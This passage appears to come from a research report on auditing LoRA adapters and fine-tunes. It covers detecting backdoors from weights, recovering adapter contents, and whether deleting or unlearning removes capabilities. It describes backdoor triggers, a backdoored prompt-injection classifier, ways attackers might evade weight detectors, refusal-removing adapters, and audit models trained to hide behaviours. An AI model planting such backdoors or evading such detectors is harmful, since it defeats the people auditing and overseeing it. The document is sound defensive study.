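A backdoor is usually a simple rule that connects a trigger to a response, so it might need only one or two strong steps. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), using three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each family, they trained 400 clean adapters on eight ordinary datasets, plus 100 poisoned adapters. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples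 made up 1%, 3% or 5% of a poisoned adapter's training data.

The detector reads the changes to four matrices in the attention block of the 21st layer only. Two determine which tokens the block draws on, the third determines what it takes from them, and the fourth writes the result back. For each matrix, the detector calculates five statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest value's share of the total, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers into one score by taking a weighted sum and converting it into a probability.

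The detectors correctly classified all 100 new adapters in each family, 50 poisoned and 50 clean. The most informative statistic differed by family. The researchers scored each statistic by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned adapter on the correct side of a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kurtosis was the most informative for Llama, with an average AUC of 0.98 over the four matrices. Entropy was the most informative for Gemma, at 0.82, and the largest value's share was for Qwen, at 0.83.

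The researchers also translated the strongest step in one of the Llama matrices into words, to see whether they could read the planted response. When 5% of the data was poisoned, some form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. When 1% was poisoned, it rarely reached the top 20, although the detector still caught those adapters.

The perfect score is largely due to how the researchers made the test adapters. They used the same two triggers and poisoning rates as for the training adapters, and drew on four of the same eight datasets for the clean ones. Only the random seeds differed. The test therefore shows that the detector can identify new copies of attacks it was trained on. An adapter from an unknown source might have a different trigger, a less conspicuous response, a different rank or ten times as much training, and harmless adapters in a public repository vary far more than the clean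 ones in this test.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. They suggest that an attacker who tried to could spread the change over more steps or more matrices. Broadly similar evasion hid backdoors from Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison.

Lelle gives more direct evidence that such signatures don't carry over well. The study's adapters make a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a model's instructions. With a poisoned adapter, the model labels a prompt harmless whenever it begins with a reference to one particular internet standard. Lelle calculated 19 summary statistics for each of 34 adapters, 30 of them poisoned. The best statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies among the 196 matrices that each adapter modifies,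 perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the other four.

The separation is too clean to be luck, but it is narrow. The lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and the clean values spanned a wider range than that. Lelle also tested the cutoff on the same adapters used to set it. Only four adapters were clean, and all four came from the same training data, so they are very little evidence of how much clean adapters vary.

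The two studies also disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Most measures of singular-value concentration did little better than chance in Lelle's tests, and Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant step. But the entropy of the changes to the feed-forward blocks had an AUC of 0.92 in the same study, and the poisoned adapters were the more concentrated ones. The feed-forward changes also grew more with poisoning than the attention changes did, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only the attention changes. The studies also used different attacks, and printing a set word may not leave the same traces as switching between two labels.

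When Lelle trained the same backdoor into a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the AUC of the best statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random numbers an adapter's training started from affected its weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a small Llama model, the same statistic fell to 0.56, but among the six adapters tested, the average size of the weight change separated every poisoned one from every clean one. Even on the original model, the cutoff set for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

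Rank is easy to account for, because adapters come with a settings file that lists it. A new base model is harder to account for, because the detector's operator must first train clean and poisoned adapters for that model. Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on test prompts, worked on both other models with its original cutoffs.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose that a repository holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and that a detector catches every poisoned one but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 999 clean adapters along with the 100 poisoned ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

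Nobody has shown that a weight-based detector is that accurate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detectors each raised no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters, but a detector that wrongly flags almost 6% of clean adapters would still pass such a test one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters like those in the repository and getting no false alarms.

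Screening could still be worthwhile, because it would cut the number of adapters that need a closer look from 100,000 to 1,099. The operator could then run the base model with and without each of those. Deleting every flagged adapter without that second check would remove ten harmless ones for each poisoned one.

### A detector that trains on no backdoors

A detector that learns from known attacks may miss new ones. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried training on unusual but harmless models instead. Their oracle is a language model with 3 billion parameters that takes the rows of another network's weight matrices and answers set questions about them, such as whether the network has dead neurons. They trained it on about 4,400 tiny networks. Some were normal, and others had enlarged weights, neurons set to zero, added noise or similar oddities. None had a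 backdoor, but some had learned something fairly close to one, a shortcut that always linked one token to one answer.

The researchers tested the oracle on 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors. Its AUC was 0.93 on a standard attack and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks, including a faint backdoor and one whose training penalised the usual statistical traces. On the standard attack in the mixture, a hand-made statistic that measures the strength of the attention weights scored 0.93, slightly better than the oracle's 0.89. On the faint backdoor, the statistic scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing, while the oracle scored 0.77. Kabra and colleagues cite a separate study by Pitzalis and colleagues, which also found that adapter detectors do worse on attacks absent from their training.

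The oracle is far from usable for screening. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it flagged 20% of clean networks. In the repository example, it would catch 94 poisoned adapters but raise almost 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be correct. The networks in the experiment had only about 2,000 parameters each.

An earlier stage of the same research suggests why weights are hard to read. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to predict a tiny network's output from its weights. When the model had to work through a whole feed-forward block at once, it reached 45% accuracy, which it could have got by ignoring the block's weights. The model could carry out each multiplication but couldn't chain them together, so it reached 99% on the whole network only after the researchers split the calculation into five separate readings and had ordinary code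 do the steps in between.

### From numbers to labels and descriptions

A flag tells an auditor that something may be wrong with an adapter, but not what the adapter is for. Programs that try to answer that second question from the file face an awkward fact about LoRA, which is that many different files describe the same adapter. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix G,

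(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

A program that reads A and B directly may therefore treat two versions of the same adapter as unrelated. Han and colleagues first convert each product of A and B into its singular values and singular vectors. These are the same for every version of the file, except for some choices of sign and order, which they settle by a fixed rule. A small transformer then reads the result. Without the conversion, the method did hardly better than programs that read the raw numbers.

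The W2T method predicted how well unseen adapters would do on a test of school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. All of those adapters had been trained on the same task with different settings. W2T also did well at identifying which facial features appeared in the photographs used to train image-generator adapters, with an AUC of 0.90. It was much weaker on text, scoring 0.61 at identifying which emotions were present in the training data of language-model adapters. W2T only assigns labels from a fixed list, so it can't reveal a property that isn't on the list.

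*LoRAcle* gives written answers to questions about an adapter without running it. It condenses the adapter into 5,376 vectors and feeds them to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that was further trained to answer questions about them. That training used about 13,400 small LoRA adapters, each trained briefly on a few documents about a topic, persona or set of facts.

On 181 adapters it had not seen, the model gave each token of the correct answer, on average, about 2.4 times the probability it gave with vectors from the wrong adapter, and about twice the probability it gave with random vectors. Its answers therefore depend on the weights, but this measure doesn't show how often the descriptions it writes itself are true. According to its model card, *LoRAcle* reliably identifies the subject and tone of a fine-tune but may attach a fact to the wrong name. That is a serious fault for an auditor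 who wants to know which company or country a module favours.

The condensing step also limits what the model can find. It keeps only the 16 strongest components for each type of matrix in each layer, and for the feed-forward matrices, all 128 experts share those 16. A behaviour that accounts for a small part of the change could therefore be missing from the model's input.

Singular values can also help an auditor question a model. In an informal experiment on the AuditBench models, researchers kept only the strongest component of each matrix in the adapter and asked the reduced model about its habits. They guessed that the strongest component would hold the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones would hold the later training not to admit it. An investigator agent then usually identified the behaviour in models that had learned it from invented documents, but the results were poor for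 models that had learned it from transcripts.

The explanation is still a guess. AuditBench suits the method because each model has one hidden behaviour. On the auditing-game model, which has 52 false beliefs, the strongest components alone revealed none of them. The experiment also required running the reduced model, so the weight analysis was only a first step.

### Recovering the instructions behind an adapter

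Short labels and summaries do not show how much detail can be recovered from a module's weights. Skill files allow a stricter test because developers have begun to compile these written instructions into adapters to save space in the prompt. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the skill file from the adapter and counted how many of the original's key instructions the reconstruction contained.

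Reading the weights was enough to tell which skill an adapter held. The adapters were very similar, with only 11.6% of the energy of their weight changes (the sum of the squared entries) specific to the skill. After subtracting what the adapters shared, the researchers used a trained program to match each one to the document for its skill. The program chose correctly from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. The researchers also translated the remaining changes into words. Of the top 40 words for each adapter, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in the documents for other skills. An auditor could use these methods to check that an adapter matches its label.

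The instructions themselves were much harder to recover. A writing model that worked from those words and similar lines in other skill documents recovered 22% of the key instructions, and 54% of what it wrote had no support in the original. A second writer that also received an encoding of the adapter's weights recovered 23%. It scored the same when the researchers gave it the encoding of a different skill's adapter, so it was producing plausible instructions without using the weights. The researchers estimated that the encoding contributed about one bit of information to a 1,000-token document, whereas identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes more than 13 bits.

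Swadha and colleagues got better results by running the adapter. They added a second adapter, trained to make the model write out the document, and recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions. With the wrong skill's adapter in place, they recovered less than 2%. They argue that an adapter affects the output only through its multiplications with the model's internal vectors. A running model performs these multiplications, but a program that only reads the weights has to work out their effect, which the language model of Kabra and colleagues failed to do.

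These recoveries mostly depended on training that had stored the document's text in the adapter. Swadha and colleagues also trained adapters only on answers influenced by a document, never on its wording, which they consider the usual case in practice. The same trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from these adapters, even though the adapters clearly carried the skill.

A further test compared reading an adapter's weights with running it, using a rule that nobody could guess. The researchers trained adapters to play a text game about household chores, and made one of them type "inventory" just before the winning move. When they translated its weight change into words, "inventory" came first, but it also came first for an adapter without the rule, along with most of the game's other commands. An agent that could play the game with and without the adapter did much better,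 stating the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions across two such rules.

### Full fine-tunes

The weight difference from a full fine-tune is much larger than a LoRA adapter and less constrained. A rank-16 LoRA adapter can change a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs along at most 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can change it along up to 4,096. Full fine-tuning may still concentrate most of the change in a few directions, but it doesn't have to.

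Training tends to use extra rank when it is available. When Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to recite documents, the rank-16 adapters spread their changes over the equivalent of about 12 equally strong directions, and the rank-64 adapters over about 41. Both stored the documents perfectly, so the task did not require the wider spread. A merged LoRA is easier to read than a full fine-tune because subtracting the base weights leaves a change with only a few large singular values, although rounding adds some noise.

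The spectral detectors have no reported results on full fine-tunes. An auditor could calculate the same statistics, but the cutoffs come from LoRA adapters, and in Lelle's tests changing the rank alone made a cutoff useless. W2T also assumes a separate adapter file, and Han and colleagues do not claim that it handles merged adapters.

*LoRAcle* accepts full fine-tunes if the user first reduces each weight difference to its 16 strongest components. It was trained only on LoRA adapters, and its model card gives no results for full fine-tunes. The reduction could easily discard a behaviour that a large commercial fine-tune learned from a few poisoned examples.

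A weight oracle would avoid the problem because it reads all of a network's weights and needs no base model for comparison. But its input grows with the network, and Kabra and colleagues expect the current approach to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

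## Does deleting a module delete the capability?

Suppose an audit finds something harmful in an adapter and the developer deletes the adapter. If it was still a separate file, deleting it restores the base model exactly. Whether this also removes the capability depends on what the base model could already do, and the developer can't find that out by checking that the file is gone.

### Getting the earlier weights back

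An unmerged adapter never changes W₀, so the operator has nothing to restore after deleting the file. Merging does change W₀, as an example with a four-entry matrix shows. Let B be the column (0.2, −0.1), A the row (0.3, 0.5) and s equal to 1. Multiplying each number in B by each number in A gives the four entries of BA.

| Matrix | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
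| Base, W₀ | 0.82 | −0.34 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Adapter, BA | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Merged, W₀ + BA | 0.88 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Merged, then BA subtracted | 0.82 | −0.34 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Merged, then rounded | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Merged, rounded, then BA subtracted | 0.84 | −0.30 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Subtracting BA from the merged matrix gives W₀ again, provided that nobody has rounded the weights since the merge. Operators often round them to save memory. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Rounding to one decimal place in the table illustrates this loss of precision. Subtracting BA from the rounded matrix gives a result that differs from W₀ by as much as 0.04, which is larger than one of the adapter's own entries. The rounding also wipes out part of the adapter. When W₀ is rounded in the same way, its bottom row becomes 0.1 and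 0.6, the same as in the rounded merged matrix, so the adapter no longer has any effect on that row.

If only the merged weights survive, nobody can reverse the merge by arithmetic, because an entry of 0.88 could be 0.82 plus 0.06 or 0.90 minus 0.02. To undo it, the developer needs a separate copy of the adapter or the base model. The insurance company in the earlier example deleted its adapter file, but it can still go back because it still has the plain base model, which its customers use. A company left with just the merged copy of a private base model could only train that copy further and hope to suppress the language.

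Some training methods, such as the ReLoRA method described by He and colleagues, merge adapters repeatedly. ReLoRA trains an adapter for a while, merges it into the base weights, then starts a fresh adapter and repeats. The final weights are the original weights plus the sum of several adapters. Subtracting the last adapter undoes only the last merge, so a full reversal needs every adapter or a copy of the original weights.

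Undoing a full fine-tune likewise requires a saved copy of the earlier weights or the weight difference. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. To remove some data later, the developer goes back to a copy saved before that data was used and retrains from there. Other researchers have applied the same idea to small added components, which need much less storage and computation to retrain than whole models. SISA guarantees that the final model was not trained on the deleted data, but it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

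### Did the adapter teach the capability or bring it out?

The insurance company's adapter teaches a programming language that the base model never saw, so deleting it leaves a model that can't write the language. Other adapters, including one that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, switch off a model's refusals. Deleting one of these brings the refusals back, but the knowledge behind the harmful answers was already in the base model, and anyone with the weights can train another adapter to bring it out.

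Many adapters add some knowledge and also rely on abilities the base model already has. The insurance adapter adds knowledge of one programming language's keywords and rules, but it relies on the base model's general ability to program. After the adapter is deleted, a programmer might still get the base model to write simple programs in that language by pasting the language's manual into the prompt.

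Asking the base model to perform the task is a poor test of whether it already had the capability, because a model can have a capability it doesn't show. In ordinary use, such a latent capability can look exactly like a missing one. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models on numerous occasions, sometimes long after release.

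The amount of training a model needs is more informative. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how few parameters a developer has to train before a pretrained model performs a task well. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For example, if the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, closing half of the gap would raise the score to 50%, and closing 95% would raise it to 77%.

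A hundred parameters are far too few to contain a skill, since even at 32 bits each they hold at most 400 bytes, or roughly 70 words of plain text. Nearly everything the model needed for the task must therefore have been in the other weights already, and the trained parameters only made the model use it. Kane and colleagues rely on the same reasoning in their audit, where they train a small share of a model's parameters and check whether a suspected behaviour appears.

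Counting parameters is still a rough measure, because a parameter can carry a lot of information or almost none. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits instead. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so an answer at 50% costs 1 bit and an answer at 25% costs 2. The excess description length, or EDL, of a training run on n examples is

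EDL = (total cost of the n training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

For example, suppose two models train on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits per new answer. One improves slowly, and its total loss over the training answers is 600 bits, so its EDL is 600 − (1,000 × 0.1) = 500 bits. The other improves sharply after a few dozen questions, and its total loss is only 130 bits, for an EDL of 30 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the slow learner took in far more information, which suggests that training taught it the task, while the fast learner probably had most of the ability beforehand.

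Experiments support this reading. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models on arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments also linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge before fine-tuning.

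EDL counts only learning that helps with new examples, so it can mislead someone who is deciding what a deletion removed. Donoway and colleagues show that training on random labels has an EDL near zero, because memorizing them doesn't help the model predict any others. An adapter that had memorized a list of customers' phone numbers would therefore have a very low EDL, even though deleting it would remove numbers the base model had never seen. Donoway and colleagues also show that whatever a model learns about rare inputs adds little to the total, so a backdoor with an unusual trigger would barely raise it.

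### How much can an adapter hold?

Measuring an adapter's storage covers the memorized material that EDL ignores. It also gives an upper limit on what deleting the adapter can remove, since the adapter can't have added more information to the model than it can hold.

Researchers have disagreed about how restrictive that limit is. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of what the base model knew. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) notes that fine-tuning datasets are tiny next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so updating every weight seems wasteful. It reports experiments showing that LoRA can match full fine-tuning if the developer adapts enough of the layers.

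Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the limit directly by training adapters on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. Random text has no grammar or facts, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. On a base model with only 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95.

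These figures are consistent with both earlier findings. The rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per parameter as full fine-tuning, so it should keep up with full fine-tuning on any dataset that fits within its capacity. Rank-1 adapters and those attached only to attention blocks stored 40% to 50% less per parameter than full fine-tuning. At equal size, adapters on feed-forward blocks stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention blocks in the small model, and more than four times as much in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

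Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter with 1.15 million parameters on the largest model they tested, which had 1.5 billion. The adapter stored about 2 bits per parameter, or some 290 kilobytes in all, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. That is plenty of room for a list of customer records or the manual of a private programming language, but very little for a field such as virology. If an adapter of that size seemed to turn a general model into an expert virologist, most of the expertise would probably have come from the base model and would remain there after the adapter was deleted.

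An adapter can store data even when its base model has learned nothing. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a randomly initialized network and let training adjust the scale of the network's output scores. Most of these adapters stored slightly more data than the same adapters did on a pretrained model. Memorized material can therefore be stored entirely in the adapter, in which case deleting the adapter file removes that material from the system.

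### The relearning test

A developer can check whether a capability has been removed by trying to bring it back. In a relearning test, she fine-tunes the changed model on a little of the removed material and measures how much of the capability returns. Knowledge that is blocked but still in the weights tends to come back quickly, whereas a model that has lost the knowledge must learn it again.

The result depends on how much training material the tester uses. Any capable model can learn some virology from enough virology textbooks, so with enough training the ability will return whether or not the removal worked. With too few examples, even intact knowledge may stay hidden. The tester therefore needs to give the same training to a second model that had never seen the material before. Suppose the training raises the changed model's score from 30% to 80%. If the second model also reaches 80%,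 the training taught both models. If the second model reaches only 35%, most of the first model's gain came from information that had survived in its weights.

For a separate adapter, this second model is the base model, and the system is identical to it after the deletion. The amount of training the base model then needs to match the deleted adapter shows how easily someone could replace it. For knowledge in fixed components, the second model would have to be pretrained again without the material. Qiu and colleagues consider this generally infeasible for large language models, because there is so much data and outside auditors can't get it.

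*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests removal using facts that can't be worked out from one another. Knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, doesn't help anyone date a different event. After a developer has tried to remove a set of such facts, the tester retrains the model on four-fifths of them and asks about the remaining fifth. She can therefore retrain on hundreds of facts without teaching the model the test answers. The experiments used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test.

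They checked the method on made-up people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some of them, then answered four-option questions about the others. Its accuracy was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the training revealed very little about the test answers.

The test comes with a strict definition of removal. A fact is gone if the weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the fact been otherwise. In symbols,

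I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the model's weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the correct answer and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model. A high score on the test shows that information remains, while a low score leaves open the possibility that a better attack would find it.

### Unlearning in fixed components

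A developer can't delete the part of a base model that holds virology, because no such part exists. She can try post-hoc unlearning, which is further training meant to take knowledge out of a finished model. She collects a forget set of texts or questions on the unwanted subject and a retain set of material that the model should still handle well. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, trains the model to minimize

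−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The loss is high when the model predicts badly, so the minus sign means that training pushes the model towards bad predictions on the forget set. α sets how strongly training preserves the model's performance on everything else. Another method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal vectors in some layers when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject and keeps them steady otherwise.

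Developers mostly judge unlearning methods by asking the model questions afterwards. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that this assumes a model's answers reveal all the knowledge it retains. The benchmark also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering its input or internal vectors. These methods preserve the model's general ability but may leave the knowledge intact.

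Some unlearning methods train only an adapter. If the base weights stay unchanged and users receive the adapter as a separate file, they can delete the adapter to restore the original model, including the capability that the developer meant to remove.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The facts to be unlearned came from pretraining and included dates of 20th-century events, academic exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. All three methods lowered the model's accuracy on these facts, though training on wrong answers lowered it least. Deeb and Roger then retrained the unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. The models reached at least 88%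 of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing alone would produce some correct answers, but far too few to reach that level.

Stronger unlearning didn't stop the model's knowledge of the dates from returning, even with RMU set so high that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%. The methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them, and the need to protect the model's other abilities doesn't explain that failure.

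Gradient difference and training on wrong answers worked better on the made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. They left a recovery rate below 35%, about what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays. RMU still left most of the information in place. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. If so, a developer who has lost the separate copy of a merged adapter might have some success using unlearning to remove what the adapter taught. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, though, and warn that tests on such facts make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

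Deeb and Roger also tested their method on a model that they knew still held the information it was supposed to have lost. They first taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored information intact. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but the relearning test soon raised it to 83%. Deeb and Roger note that the test might fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The test also doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practice on one program helps with others. For those skills, a tester has to return to comparing the model with one that never had the skill.

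### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

Unlearning might fail because it changes the wrong weights. To test this, researchers need a model in which they know where the information is stored. They can't rely on a tool for locating knowledge, because they would have no independent way to check it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the information would be stored before the model saw the data.

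The researchers continued pretraining two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the training text was about a person in one group, only that group's weights could change. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other three contained those to retain.

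The researchers then ran three unlearning methods and measured whether each had changed the right weights. They scored each method by the AUC for distinguishing those weights from all the others based on how each weight had changed. None scored much above 0.5, the result expected from indiscriminate changes. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO was the best of the three at stopping the model from giving the addresses, but its score, the highest of the three, was only 0.515. Good behaviour on the questions was therefore almost no evidence that a method had altered the stored information.

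For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues tested OracleGrad, a version of gradient difference applied only to the weights they knew held the unwanted details. It scored 0.915. They then fine-tuned every unlearned model on details of other invented people and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten people each model exposed at least once in 200 attempts. Many people's email addresses leaked after unlearning with the two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing it, fewer leaked after SimNPO, and the fewest leaked after OracleGrad.

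Precision doesn't fully explain the results. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO withstood the fine-tuning as well as OracleGrad did, even though it changed weights almost indiscriminately. The two methods also use different training objectives, so their difference on email addresses may not be due only to which weights they changed. No developer has such a map for an ordinary model, whose memories may not be stored in any particular place. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that when training involves sensitive data, it may be better to confine the data to chosen parameters or modules from the start. Roland and colleagues' reserved modules do this for whole subjects.

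Other researchers are still improving post-hoc methods. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a model settles on its answer. They copied a single internal vector from a model trained on facts about invented authors into one that had never seen those facts. The second model's accuracy in predicting the words of the answers rose from 61% to 100%, so the vector already held the answer, and the remaining layers only had to turn it into words. The layer where this happened varied widely between questions. TULIP estimates the right layer for each question, whereas earlier methods intervene at the same layer for all of them.

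Kim and colleagues compared the resulting models with one that had never seen the forgotten facts, using a statistical test whose p-value is close to 1 when two models are hard to tell apart. When they removed 5% of the authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TULIP scored 0.89 and the best of five older methods scored 0.54. TULIP removed real hazardous knowledge less completely. Accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 58.9% to 52.8%.

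TULIP withstood rounding the model's weights to 8 bits, which left its score at 0.92, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the score to 0.30. Kim and colleagues suggest that TULIP's changes are too localized to survive coarse rounding. Rounding erased part of the adapter in the four-entry matrix in a similar way. TULIP held up well against their other attack, which used rephrased questions. Neither attack retrains the model, so these results can't show whether TULIP would do better than the older methods on Deeb and Roger's test.

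### When hiding a capability may be enough

Post-hoc unlearning is defensible because it works on existing models and costs far less than pretraining a new one on filtered data. Deeb and Roger themselves say that safety may require only that dangerous information is hard enough to reach. Customers who can use a model only through a company's website can't fine-tune it, so they can't run a relearning attack. For such a company, unlearning could be a useful addition to refusals and output filters even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

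But the company must then show that customers can't get at the knowledge by ordinary questioning, which is hard to show. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people used handwritten prompts to get hazardous information out of RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. In another case, changing the format of the questions was enough to recover information from an unlearned model. If the company later publishes the weights, has them stolen or starts to offer fine-tuning, it also loses the protection its defence relied on.

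Unlearning is therefore easier to justify for a model that stays on the developer's servers than for one that anyone can download. People who have the weights can repeat Deeb and Roger's retraining, and if the developer used one of the older unlearning methods, they would recover most of what it was meant to remove.

### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting an adapter also doesn't delete copies elsewhere. The insurance company might delete its adapter file and forget the merged copy on a programmer's laptop. People who downloaded a published adapter keep it unless they delete it too.

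A developer who destroys every copy of a module may still be able to recreate it. Donoway and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which two people start with identical models and agree on every detail of the training procedure, but only one has the full training data and the other has just the questions. If the first person sends the answers in coded form, the second can rebuild exactly the same trained model without receiving its weights. Real training runs are harder to reproduce exactly, but an adapter that behaves the same way would serve most purposes. Permanent removal therefore requires deleting the training data as well, or at least keeping it from anyone who has the base model.

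The capability may also have passed into another model. Companies often train one model on text written by another, which is called distillation. If the insurance company had used its merged copy to write thousands of example programs and trained a smaller model on them, the smaller model could write the language even after every file of the original adapter was deleted. It would contain no part of that adapter, so comparing the files would not reveal the connection.

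How much information a model picks up from a module's outputs probably depends on how the model is trained. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training examples. An adapter trained to reproduce the answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning, which generated its own answers and whose only feedback was a reward for correct ones, stored none because it rarely or never produced a secret by chance. A model trained to copy a deleted module's outputs could therefore retain private details that appeared in them, so a developer who wants to remove those details has to trace where both the module's file and its outputs went.

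## Can a capability be trained into a removable part from the start?

Unlearning applied after training often leaves knowledge in place because ordinary pretraining spreads it over weights that the model also uses for other subjects. A developer who has not yet trained her model has better options. She can filter the sensitive subject out of the training data. Or she can train on all the data, but choose in advance which weights will learn from the sensitive text, and delete those weights later.

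Researchers treat data filtering as the standard that other methods should match, because a model that never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants a version with virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to pretrain two models. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take 16. Filtering also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

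### From separate experts to routed updates

In 2021 Gururangan and colleagues proposed DEMix layers, which give each subject its own feed-forward block in every layer. The label on a text decides which block runs, whereas an ordinary mixture-of-experts model uses a learned router. Switching off a subject's block gives roughly the model the developer would have got by leaving that subject out of the training data. But only one block per layer runs at a time, so each has to learn basic language from its own subject's text, and a small subject doesn't supply enough. DEMix also needs complete labels. If half the virology papers have no label, that half trains the general block, which then learns virology.

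Gradient routing lets the whole model take part in a prediction and controls only which weights learn from it. During training, software calculates a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the prediction. Ordinary training applies all these changes. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, first multiplies some of them by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form,

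new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

With a mask of 1, the weight learns as usual. With a mask of 0, it stays as it was.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the learning signal in the middle layers for every position of the internal vector except one. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" as well as "California", although they had blocked the signal only for "California".

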